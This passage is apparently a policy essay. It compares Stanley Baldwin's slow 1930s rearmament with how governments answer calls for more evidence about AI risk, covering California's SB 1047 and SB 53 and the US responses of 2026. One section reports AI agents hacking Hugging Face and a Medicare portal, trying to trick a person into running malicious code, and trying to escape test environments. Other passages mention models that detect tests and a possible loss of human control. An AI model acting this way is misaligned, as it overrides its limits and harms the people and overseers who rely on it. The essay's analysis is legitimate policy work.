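The missing words clear Baldwin of the charge of deceit, but in the full speech he still tells the House that his judgement of the voters had affected when the country rearmed. He says that the government did not arm without a mandate, apart from a slightly larger air programme, and that doing what Churchill wanted would have "defeated entirely the end I had in view". Churchill's objection about machine tools doesn't depend on any misquotation, and Baldwin's answer to it was weak. No election was due before 1936, and ordering lathes was very unlikely to bring down a government with a majority of several hundred.

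Baldwin may also have made himself sound more timid than he had been. Williamson reports that Baldwin's cabinet colleagues were bewildered by an account of their record that they considered misleadingly weak. Baldwin's son Windham later argued that in 1933 and 1934 ministers had thought nothing bigger than the air expansion was necessary or desirable, given what they knew about German arms and their hopes of an agreement, so they had not been holding back a large programme. If Windham was right, Baldwin used voters as an excuse for a delay that had other causes, and the excuse did him more harm than the original accusation.

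Baldwin at first said he had nothing to retract, according to *Mr. Baldwin's Speech*, a New Zealand Herald report of an address he gave in Glasgow later that month. He complained that people had blamed the government both for rearming at all and for not starting two years sooner. He still believed that 1935 was the earliest the country would have agreed to rearm.

### What Baldwin told voters in 1935

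Baldwin made his intention to rearm clear in the 1935 election campaign. He opened it by declaring that he would not remain in office unless he had the power to strengthen all three armed forces. Labour warned in its manifesto that he planned "a vast and expensive rearmament programme". Michael Foot, a young Labour candidate who would later help to ruin Baldwin's reputation, attacked him for seeking a mandate to rearm. The historian A. L. Rowse, also a Labour candidate, told voters that Britain was already "perfectly well equipped for all defensive purposes", but in 1941 he accused Baldwin of betraying the British people. A left-wing writer had made the opposite complaint in 1937, that Baldwin misled voters in order to arm more.

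Baldwin was much less open about the scale of rearmament. On 31 October 1935 he told the Peace Society, a Quaker foundation, "I give you my word there will be no great armaments." Two days earlier he had denied that there was any question of "huge armaments or materially increased forces". Churchill said in the 1936 debate that these statements baffled him, because an air force equal to Germany's was bound to be huge. Williamson (2020) explains the Peace Society pledge as a reply to the peace movement's slogan that great armaments lead inevitably to war. That accounts for the phrase, but a voter who heard it would not have expected the programme that followed. Officials were already drawing it up, and a week after the election they recommended raising total defence spending to more than £1 billion over five years.

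Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor of the exchequer, had wanted to make rearmament the main issue of the campaign, but Baldwin preferred to present it as Britain's contribution to the League of Nations. Williamson treats this as a difference over presentation, since both men supported the same policy. Baldwin's choice was shrewd given the results of the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll completed in June by the League of Nations Union, a campaigning group. Of the more than 11 million people who took part, about 6.75 million agreed that countries should use force together if necessary to stop an aggressor, and a little over 2 million disagreed.

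Lewis takes those answers as a sign that Baldwin could have been bolder. But the question was about joint action by many countries, and over 10 million of the same respondents had voted for reducing armaments by international agreement. They had also chosen to take part in a poll organised by League supporters, so they were not a fair sample of the country. The ballot suggests that voters would accept rearmament as part of an international effort, which is how Baldwin presented it. It is harder to say whether they would have accepted it purely as a national necessity.

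The government's supporters won 432 seats to Labour's 154, which Lewis treats as further evidence that a braver campaign would have been safe. But politicians had less reason for confidence before the vote. J. P. D. Dunbabin's *British Rearmament in the 1930s* (1975) cites an estimate from that year's by-elections that put the Conservatives only about four points ahead of Labour. Baldwin also ran a reassuring campaign, so the result can't show how a blunt one would have done.

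Stannage ended his East Fulham article by reviving the charge that Baldwin deceived the country in 1935. He also suggested that the government and Labour had no essential difference over rearmament. Dunbabin replied that this was too simple. He pointed out that "mandate" is a loose term, meaning that a party has put an issue before the voters, even if the election was also about other issues. Baldwin had a mandate by that standard, because he had told the country that Germany was dangerous and that he meant to rearm, though he encouraged it to think that rearmament would cost less than it did.

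### Other reasons for slow rearmament

A minister who wanted more aircraft in 1934 had to persuade the Treasury as well as the voters. Britain had had a financial crisis in 1931, and Chamberlain, as Chancellor, controlled the money. When officials proposed a first programme to repair the forces, he roughly halved the army's share and favoured the air force. Dunbabin notes that Baldwin also worried that the upkeep of bigger forces would commit the country to high spending for "a generation". A careful finance minister could have given these reasons even if he never had to face an election.

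In the 1936 debate, Baldwin placed some of the blame on the government of 1924 to 1929. He reminded the House that it had cut the armed services because it hoped for disarmament and expected no major war within ten years. Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had agreed to those cuts.

Hopes for disarmament lasted into the 1930s. While the Geneva disarmament conference continued, a large arms programme would have suggested that Britain expected it to fail. These hopes were defensible at first but became less so once Germany had left the conference. Hansard records Churchill's complaint that the government had continued one-sided disarmament as an experiment, and that the ministers who had urged it were now the loudest in pointing out its folly.

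Limited industrial capacity is a more doubtful explanation for delay in the early years. According to an economic history that Dunbabin quotes, the British economy had enough slack to avoid shortages until 1937. Many workers were unemployed in 1934, but few of them could make aircraft engines, and specialised firms later became a bottleneck. Baldwin told the Commons in 1936 that he would not disrupt trade by forcing factories to put military orders first. Churchill answered such arguments with a story about Woolwich Arsenal, which had ordered gun lathes from a French company. The French company tried to buy the bearings from a British firm, which chose a German order instead because it did not know the lathes were for the British army. The British firm's American branch eventually made the bearings. Blame avoidance did not cause this delay, and a better-organised supply ministry might have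 saved months without losing the government any votes.

Starting sooner would not have produced the air force of 1940 any earlier. The Hurricane and the Spitfire, the fighters that defended Britain in the summer of 1940, first flew in November 1935 and March 1936, so a large order in 1934 would have bought biplanes. Factories and machine tools would have kept their value, however, which is why Churchill's couple of million pounds is the most persuasive figure in the dispute. Churchill was no better than the government at predicting the war. Williamson observes that everyone who argued for more bombers, including Churchill, wrongly expected the bombers to deter Hitler and the French army to hold.

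The opposition parties, Labour and the Liberals, opposed all rearmament until October 1935, and opposed a purely national programme until July 1937. A Labour victory in 1933 or 1934 would have put a party committed to disarmament in power, so even a leader who cared only about Britain's defences might have shared Baldwin's fear of losing and waited for a safer moment. Churchill accepted this in his memoirs, where he wrote that Baldwin was not clinging to office and feared that the Socialists would do even less. This reasoning resembles Weaver's point that politicians have to survive before they can pursue anything else. It is also convenient for any party leader to believe, because it makes staying in power look like a public duty.

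The case firmly supports only the first premise of the five-step argument. Baldwin himself said that fear of the voters shaped the timing of rearmament in 1933 and 1934, and it also shaped the presentation of rearmament in 1935. But he was less afraid of a false alarm than of voters objecting to new weapons immediately, before anyone could know whether Germany would attack. Many voters believed that the weapons would help to cause a war, an objection that does not apply to a flood barrier. Better evidence about Germany would have helped Baldwin only if it had also persuaded the public, and he thought that events in Europe had persuaded them by 1935.

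### Blame after 1940

Churchill later wrote that Baldwin retired in May 1937 "loaded with honours and enshrined in public esteem". Publishers competed for his memoirs. His reputation began to suffer in 1938, as Germany took Austria and part of Czechoslovakia and Britain's earlier rearmament programmes came to look too small. It collapsed in the summer of 1940, after the German army drove British forces out of France.

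*Guilty Men*, a short book published that July under the pseudonym "Cato", blamed the defeat on a handful of politicians. Michael Foot and two other journalists wrote it while working for Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner who had feuded with Baldwin since 1923. The book did not mention that Beaverbrook's papers had supported Chamberlain's concessions to Hitler and had insisted until August 1939 that there would be no war. The first printings misdated the East Fulham by-election to 1935, which made Baldwin's remarks about it seem to refer to that year's general election.

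Baldwin received waves of abusive letters. In 1942 officials took gates and railings from his house for scrap metal, and a Conservative MP, Alan Graham, told the Commons that Baldwin needed his gates "to protect him from the just indignation of the mob". Graham had strongly supported Baldwin's case for rearmament in 1935. Ernest Bevin, the wartime minister of labour, had privately told Baldwin he was angry that people were blaming one man for a national failure. But in April 1945, with an election coming, Bevin said publicly that Baldwin had won the 1935 election on "a self-confessed lie".

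Baldwin was blamed partly because blaming him suited almost everyone. Williamson argues that a story about a few guilty individuals let the parties, the newspapers and most politicians forget what they had said themselves. Labour and the Liberals had voted against rearmament, and many Conservatives had supported Chamberlain to the end. Chamberlain's followers claimed that Baldwin's refusal to rearm had forced Chamberlain to make concessions to Hitler, although Chamberlain himself had set the spending limits. Baldwin was an easy target because he was retired and would not answer. He thought a public reply would only provoke more abuse, and he did not want a quarrel in wartime.

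Baldwin's private defence was that the information about German arms had been unreliable, that Hitler had still seemed to want agreements, and that nobody had foreseen the fall of France. This excuse of unclear evidence had some truth in it, but hardly anyone accepted it in 1940, because people knew by then what Hitler had gone on to do and had a quotation from 1936 in which Baldwin seemed to admit that he had known all along.

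Correcting the record took decades. Bassett's article had little effect when it appeared a year after Baldwin's death. G. M. Young, Baldwin's chosen biographer, had access to cabinet papers but dismissed the article as unimportant and repeated the charge in 1952. In the late 1950s a former official, Sir Graham Vincent, worked with Windham Baldwin on a book about defence preparations. Vincent found a record of a private meeting in July 1936 at which Baldwin had told Churchill and others that the election had given him a "perfectly free hand on arms". Cabinet Office staff wondered whether it would be "politically expedient" to reveal this, and the government eventually blocked the book on the ground that former officials could not publish such material. Historians could read the cabinet's papers freely only after 1967.

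Blame that came so late can't have affected the decisions it was about. In 1934 Baldwin could lose an election within two years, whereas the anger of 1940 depended on a war that might never happen and a French collapse that no one expected. A leader unusually concerned with posterity might still worry about such blame. Baldwin did think about how history would judge him, but this seems to have made him calmer, since he believed that only people living fifty years later could judge a prime minister fairly.

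Baldwin's disgrace may have influenced later leaders. Williamson notes that Churchill's version of the 1930s still shapes how British and American leaders see the world. Anthony Eden, who had been Baldwin's foreign secretary, compared Egypt's President Nasser with the dictators of the 1930s when he sent British troops to the Suez Canal in 1956, and the failure of that expedition helped to end his career. He and others had learned that Baldwin saw the danger and lied about it to win votes, a story that makes hesitation look like cowardice. In fact, the government rearmed late and cautiously for several reasons at once, and that record would have been a less exciting but better guide. The old story still had influence in the early 1980s, when some Conservative MPs tried to have a statue of Baldwin put up outside the chamber of the House of Commons and Michael Foot, by then leader of the Labour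 party, blocked it.

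## Asking for more evidence about AI: a standard or an excuse?

Baldwin's government couldn't know how many aircraft Germany would have, but it knew what an air force could do. Governments have less evidence about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the dangers experts describe, such as a catastrophic loss of human control over AI systems, have never happened, and the companies that build the systems hold much of the relevant evidence. Many scientists, investors and politicians have responded by asking for better evidence before governments pass strict laws. They may simply be careful, but a leader who wanted an excuse to wait would ask for the same thing.

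### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments began after a summit in 2023, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious dangers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

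An ineffective policy can do harm as well as waste money. If a law required every new model to pass a safety test that turned out to measure the wrong thing, companies would keep paying for the test and the public would trust any model that passed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A law built around those tests would have treated both groups of models as equally safe.

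Part of the dilemma comes from gaps in the science. Developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. More research should help. But companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as what safety problems arose during development, and they have internal systems more capable than any the public can try. Waiting won't bring this information out, because companies often have commercial reasons to withhold it.

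The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about loss of control. If that danger is real, dealing with it will take a lot of technical work in advance, and in some scenarios of very rapid progress there would not be enough time to do that work once the danger became clear. But preparation costs money, and the danger may never appear.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind expect precautions to backfire more often when the evidence is limited, but don't think anyone can wait for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. They would still put off work on some risks, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a dangerous capability will arise. They also think capabilities seldom jump suddenly if the resources going into AI grow smoothly. If they are wrong, there will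 be less time to prepare than they expect.

### The case for a high standard

In September 2024 seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the evidence of AI's risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", because a major law may do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the danger it addresses.

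They give the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The European Union and the Biden administration had both adopted such thresholds without solid evidence for the numbers. A poorly chosen threshold can burden developers of harmless models if it is too low or miss dangerous models if it is too high.

They also want researchers to measure "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with older technology. If a criminal can find a recipe for poison with a search engine, stopping a chatbot from giving it to him has drawbacks and protects hardly anyone. None of this has anything to do with blame, because even a regulator whom nobody could criticise would have reason to avoid writing a bad rule.

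Bommasani and colleagues don't recommend doing nothing, either. They expect much more powerful and risky models soon, and ask for more openness from developers, reporting of harms and an early warning system. They also propose a blueprint that would match particular discoveries, such as a dangerous new capability, with policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a discovery is could still agree in advance on how to respond to it.

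Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, makes a more radical objection with Sayash Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least equals people at almost all mental tasks. They write that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this passage and reports that Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to avoid commitments based on speculative estimates.

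The minister's officials could base their one-in-ten flood warning on decades of river levels, but nobody has comparable records for AGI. That is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. A government still has to choose, though, because if it does nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as too small to justify action.

People who disagree about how likely an AI disaster is can still agree on some cheap measures. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a restriction that costs $5 billion and halves the chance of it is worth having if that chance is above 10%. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and cuts the chance by a fiftieth is worth having above 0.5%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 8% should therefore agree to reject the restriction and accept the reporting rule.

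### Evidence that nobody collects

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it too strictly will keep overlooking the same kinds of risk.

One bias in the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could learn little from it. Another comes from what is easy to measure. Developers can test whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people are harder to find and often remain.

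Past success can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Evidence about AI can also be biased towards overstating the danger. A company may exaggerate how dangerous its model is to make it sound powerful, and safety researchers often design experiments to provoke bad behaviour. These biases are also a reason to collect better evidence, but they weaken the assumption that existing evidence always understates the danger.

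A more serious problem is that some evidence will never exist unless a law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design fault, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. Companies therefore have the same reason as the flood minister to prefer that nobody writes the warning down. Waiting for them to document the dangers voluntarily could delay government action for a very long time.

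Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, since people need the information.

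They list fifteen process measures that would produce evidence about AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States only one.

Opponents say that such rules would burden developers and could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do even the most burdensome things on the list. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. The second reply is a good argument to put to a voter, but it gives a company with something to hide another reason to resist. Casper and colleagues are also too quick to treat the drawbacks as small. Registering a model takes some paperwork,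 but an independent assessment could be expensive, and a badly designed reporting rule can become entrenched like any other rule.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency. They differ mainly over how much study should come first. The 2024 call ends with four milestones, beginning with a classification of AI risks. Casper and colleagues object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them, and that an existing database of AI risks arguably meets the first one already.

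### Tobacco, oil and swine flu

Casper and colleagues print three statements and invite readers to guess which concern AI. The statements come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. All three make much the same argument, that current evidence does not justify the proposed action.

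They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret helping the company play down the dangers of smoking. He called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives more of this history, from the tobacco and oil industries. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, and that warning was a single mild line. One tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". ExxonMobil's own researchers accurately modelled global warming while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

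These companies denied what their own research had shown, but some AI companies have published warnings about their own products. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Bommasani and Singer say they aren't accusing AI companies of having the tobacco industry's motives. They conclude from these cases that someone independent should check what companies say about risk.

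The comparison also relies on selected cases. Smoking and climate change turned out to be real dangers, so the people who asked for more evidence now look dishonest or foolish. Someone who asked for more evidence about swine flu in March 1976 would have sounded much the same and been right. Green's "always" is therefore too strong. The history proves that people have asked for evidence to delay action, but we can't infer from it how often they do.

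### California vetoes one bill and signs another

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the largest and most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

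In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

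Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Governor Newsom was contradicting himself by saying the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the risks were urgent but the state must be cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's call for safety protocols, since the bill would have required them. Newsom could have wanted both early action and a better bill without contradicting himself. But his request for analysis was vague, because he didn't say what result would justify a law.

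Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom announced he would look into the issue with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and other experts. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that Li had criticised the bill. She was also one of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 call, and one of five whom Casper and colleagues criticise for not disclosing their ties to companies that regulation might affect. A governor who wanted experts to recommend doing nothing might have chosen her for these reasons.

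The experts published their final report on 17 June 2025, with Bommasani as one of its two lead writers. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of several dangers had grown since the veto, including the danger that AI would help novices make biological weapons. They also rejected the idea that governments must see a harm before acting on it, pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. They recommended published safety practices, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

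One argument against waiting for more evidence is that delay can entrench a bad design, just as early regulation can entrench a bad rule. The early internet is an example. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and infected 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. By then, the weaknesses in the design were difficult to remove.

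Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of the most advanced models |
| Safety plans | Submit them to the attorney general | Publish them |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
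| What developers could be penalised for | Harm or an imminent threat to public safety, among other things | Breaking the law's own requirements |
| New state body | A board to oversee the most advanced models | A consortium to plan a public computing cluster |

SB 53 also lets companies and the public report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects whistleblowers. A state department must recommend updates to the law every year, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). This partly answers the worry about entrenchment, although the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

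The veto delayed regulation. SB 1047 would have started to take effect in January 2025, whereas most of SB 53 took effect in January 2026. California had no AI catastrophe in between, but that is weak evidence that the delay was safe, just as Challenger's nine successful missions were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

There was probably some learning too. Newsom appointed named experts, they finished within nine months, and he signed a law based on their work. Many governments do less with the studies they commission. But the new law, SB 53, did little to meet his main complaint about SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out that both apply only to large developers. In the text of SB 53, published in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models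 might later pose a catastrophic risk and need another law.

The experts called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, which may have changed Newsom's mind, or the complaint may never have mattered much to him. The new law left out several requirements that could have cost companies the most, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it a "pared-back successor" to a bill that Newsom vetoed amid industry opposition. Casper and colleagues' distinction offers a more respectable reason for the same cuts, because a rule that produces information needs less evidence to justify it than one that restricts what companies do.

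Fear of blame is a less convincing explanation. If a disaster had followed Newsom's veto, critics would have quoted his own statement that the state could not wait for one. He may have worried about being blamed for driving companies away, since he boasted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he would also have vetoed the bill if he sincerely thought it would damage the state's economy.

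### What people do after asking for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Bommasani and colleagues had asked for research on marginal risk that September, and the California report recommended that policymakers focus on it. Casado's firm invests in AI companies and could lose money if they were regulated, whereas most of the academics had less at stake. A politician who feared blame could make the same argument. Nobody could identify the speaker's motive from the words alone, and the argument might be right whatever the motive was.

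Their behaviour gives better clues. The table sets out what one would expect from a person with only one of the three motives.

| | Scientific caution | Commercial interest | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What finding would change your mind? | Names one in advance | Avoids naming one, or asks for more once it arrives | Keeps the question vague |
| Would you support a rule that produces the evidence? | Yes, if it is well designed | Not if the results could hurt profits | Prefers a long study to a clear written warning |
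| How do you treat predictions that regulation will do harm? | Applies the same standard to them | Accepts them easily | Accepts them if they support waiting |
| What do you do when strong evidence arrives? | Supports action | Finds a new objection | Acts once the excuse has gone |

The third question is easy to overlook. In their 2024 letter, the members of Congress criticised SB 1047 for emphasising hypothetical risks, but they also warned that it could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. That was a prediction about a law that had never been in force. They may have had better evidence for it than for an AI catastrophe, since economists have studied how other industries respond to regulation, but a consistent sceptic would ask to see that evidence too.

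None of these signs is conclusive. A large AI company might support reporting rules because smaller competitors would struggle to comply with them. A cautious scientist might oppose a rule because it asks for useless information. Most people also have more than one motive.

Bommasani acted as a cautious scientist would. He asked for better evidence in 2024 and then helped write a report that recommended ways to get it. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he was not simply stalling, at least on rules that produce information. His response to a rule that restricts AI is harder to predict, because SB 53 does not specify any finding that would require the state to stop a company from releasing a model.

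## How governments have responded to AI danger signals

In 2026 governments received much of the evidence about AI that cautious politicians had been asking for. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found in August that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. By late September, the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026).

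AI developers also warned of the danger. OpenAI paused some of its training and asked for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for companies to pace the development of new models. xAI founder Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

Some of these signals are weaker than they sound. Companies run their models hundreds of thousands of times, often in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so even a low rate of it adds up to thousands of incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports, for example, that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs. Anthropic said the model could not have completed the task any other way.

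In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly that AI systems may soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, which could compress years of progress into months and leave people unable to control the result. The group includes scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as university researchers. They call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. After reading the paper, a leader could still cite uncertainty as a reason not to act, but could hardly claim to have had no warning.

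### Self-policing in Washington

On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies promised to put controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it leaves open turning the promises into law "over time".

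Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating AI companies. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

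Both of Trump's measures could be ways to avoid blame. Under the accord, every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If an AI system caused a disaster, Trump could say its maker had broken a promise. The force's report is due around the start of February, three months after the midterm elections of 3 November.

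But Trump has also made public statements that an officeholder who feared blame would avoid, because opponents could quote them after a disaster. The flood minister is safest if she never puts a refusal in writing for the same reason. Trump has publicly refused AI rules several times. In September he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing courts could deal with any wrongdoing, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. He has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", Hindustan Times reports.

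He also gave up an easy way to shift blame for an AI disaster, which was to let the states regulate AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order's stated aim was a single national framework that would help the country keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two months later the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. The bill, which would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents, died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*).

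The Super Intelligence Force looks more like stalling. It has a deadline and a rough question, but no decision depends on its answer. Cybernews reports that the force's charter is to find ways to improve the government's response to incidents "under existing authorities", which seems to leave out new laws. Trump had already said he would not restrict the industry. The force may be mainly for show, which would make it a presentational strategy in Hood's terms.

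*For Trump, everything about AI is ‘Super’* (2026), an editorial in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles persuaded Trump to intervene more after the cyberattacks and a wave of resignations at AI companies. If so, the danger signals affected his advisers. In the editorial's view, Trump himself is still more interested in renaming AI than in regulating it.

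### Disbelief, China and the industry

Trump may not believe the warnings. If he thinks the probability of disaster is close to zero, his threshold for acting hardly matters. He has taken some dangers seriously, however. In November the Justice Department set up a task force against foreign adversaries and criminals who misuse AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. The task force does not seem to cover systems that escape their makers' control, as happened in July.

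The reason he gives most often is competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing of the accord, adding that there would probably be no second place. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Anyone who sincerely believes this will demand strong evidence before slowing American companies down, because acting on a false alarm could let China win. That demand would come from a judgement about the national interest, right or wrong, rather than from a wish to avoid blame.

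The administration's chip policy casts some doubt on this explanation. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, although none had shipped. A government that cared above all about winning would have more reason to keep the chips at home, though officials have argued that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

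Industry influence explains the chip sales better than the accord, because some of the companies wanted more from the accord. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Lobbying also seems to work best on politicians who already agree, and the industry's record with others is poor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

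### A bill waits for the election

Congress was also slow to act on AI. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into parts. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the parts had reached the House floor by 17 September.

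The part most relevant to disasters is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to write plans for managing severe risks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the June draft and was not inspired by the Hugging Face attack, which happened less than two weeks before he introduced it. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, when the House would be back from the election.

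This delay looks like agenda limitation, since it let members of the House campaign without having voted on AI safety. But committee boundaries and the usual election recess could have caused it on their own, and Obernolte himself complained about the slowness. The committees' behaviour since the election also suggests a motive other than avoiding blame. Some Democrats wanted a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Leaders who wanted to pass the blame to someone else would have welcomed the panel, so these leaders evidently expected AI to bring them more power or credit than blame.

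The election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes what they want on AI safety. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards, independent audits before a model's release, and mandatory incident reports. Democratic leaders of House committees have asked five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

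They will struggle to pass strict laws because, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, they lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate and the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a veto. If little becomes law before 2029, these limits will explain much of it. The limits also make it less politically risky to propose strict bills, because a politician can claim credit for one that Trump is sure to veto and never answer for the consequences it would have had.

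### States that didn't wait

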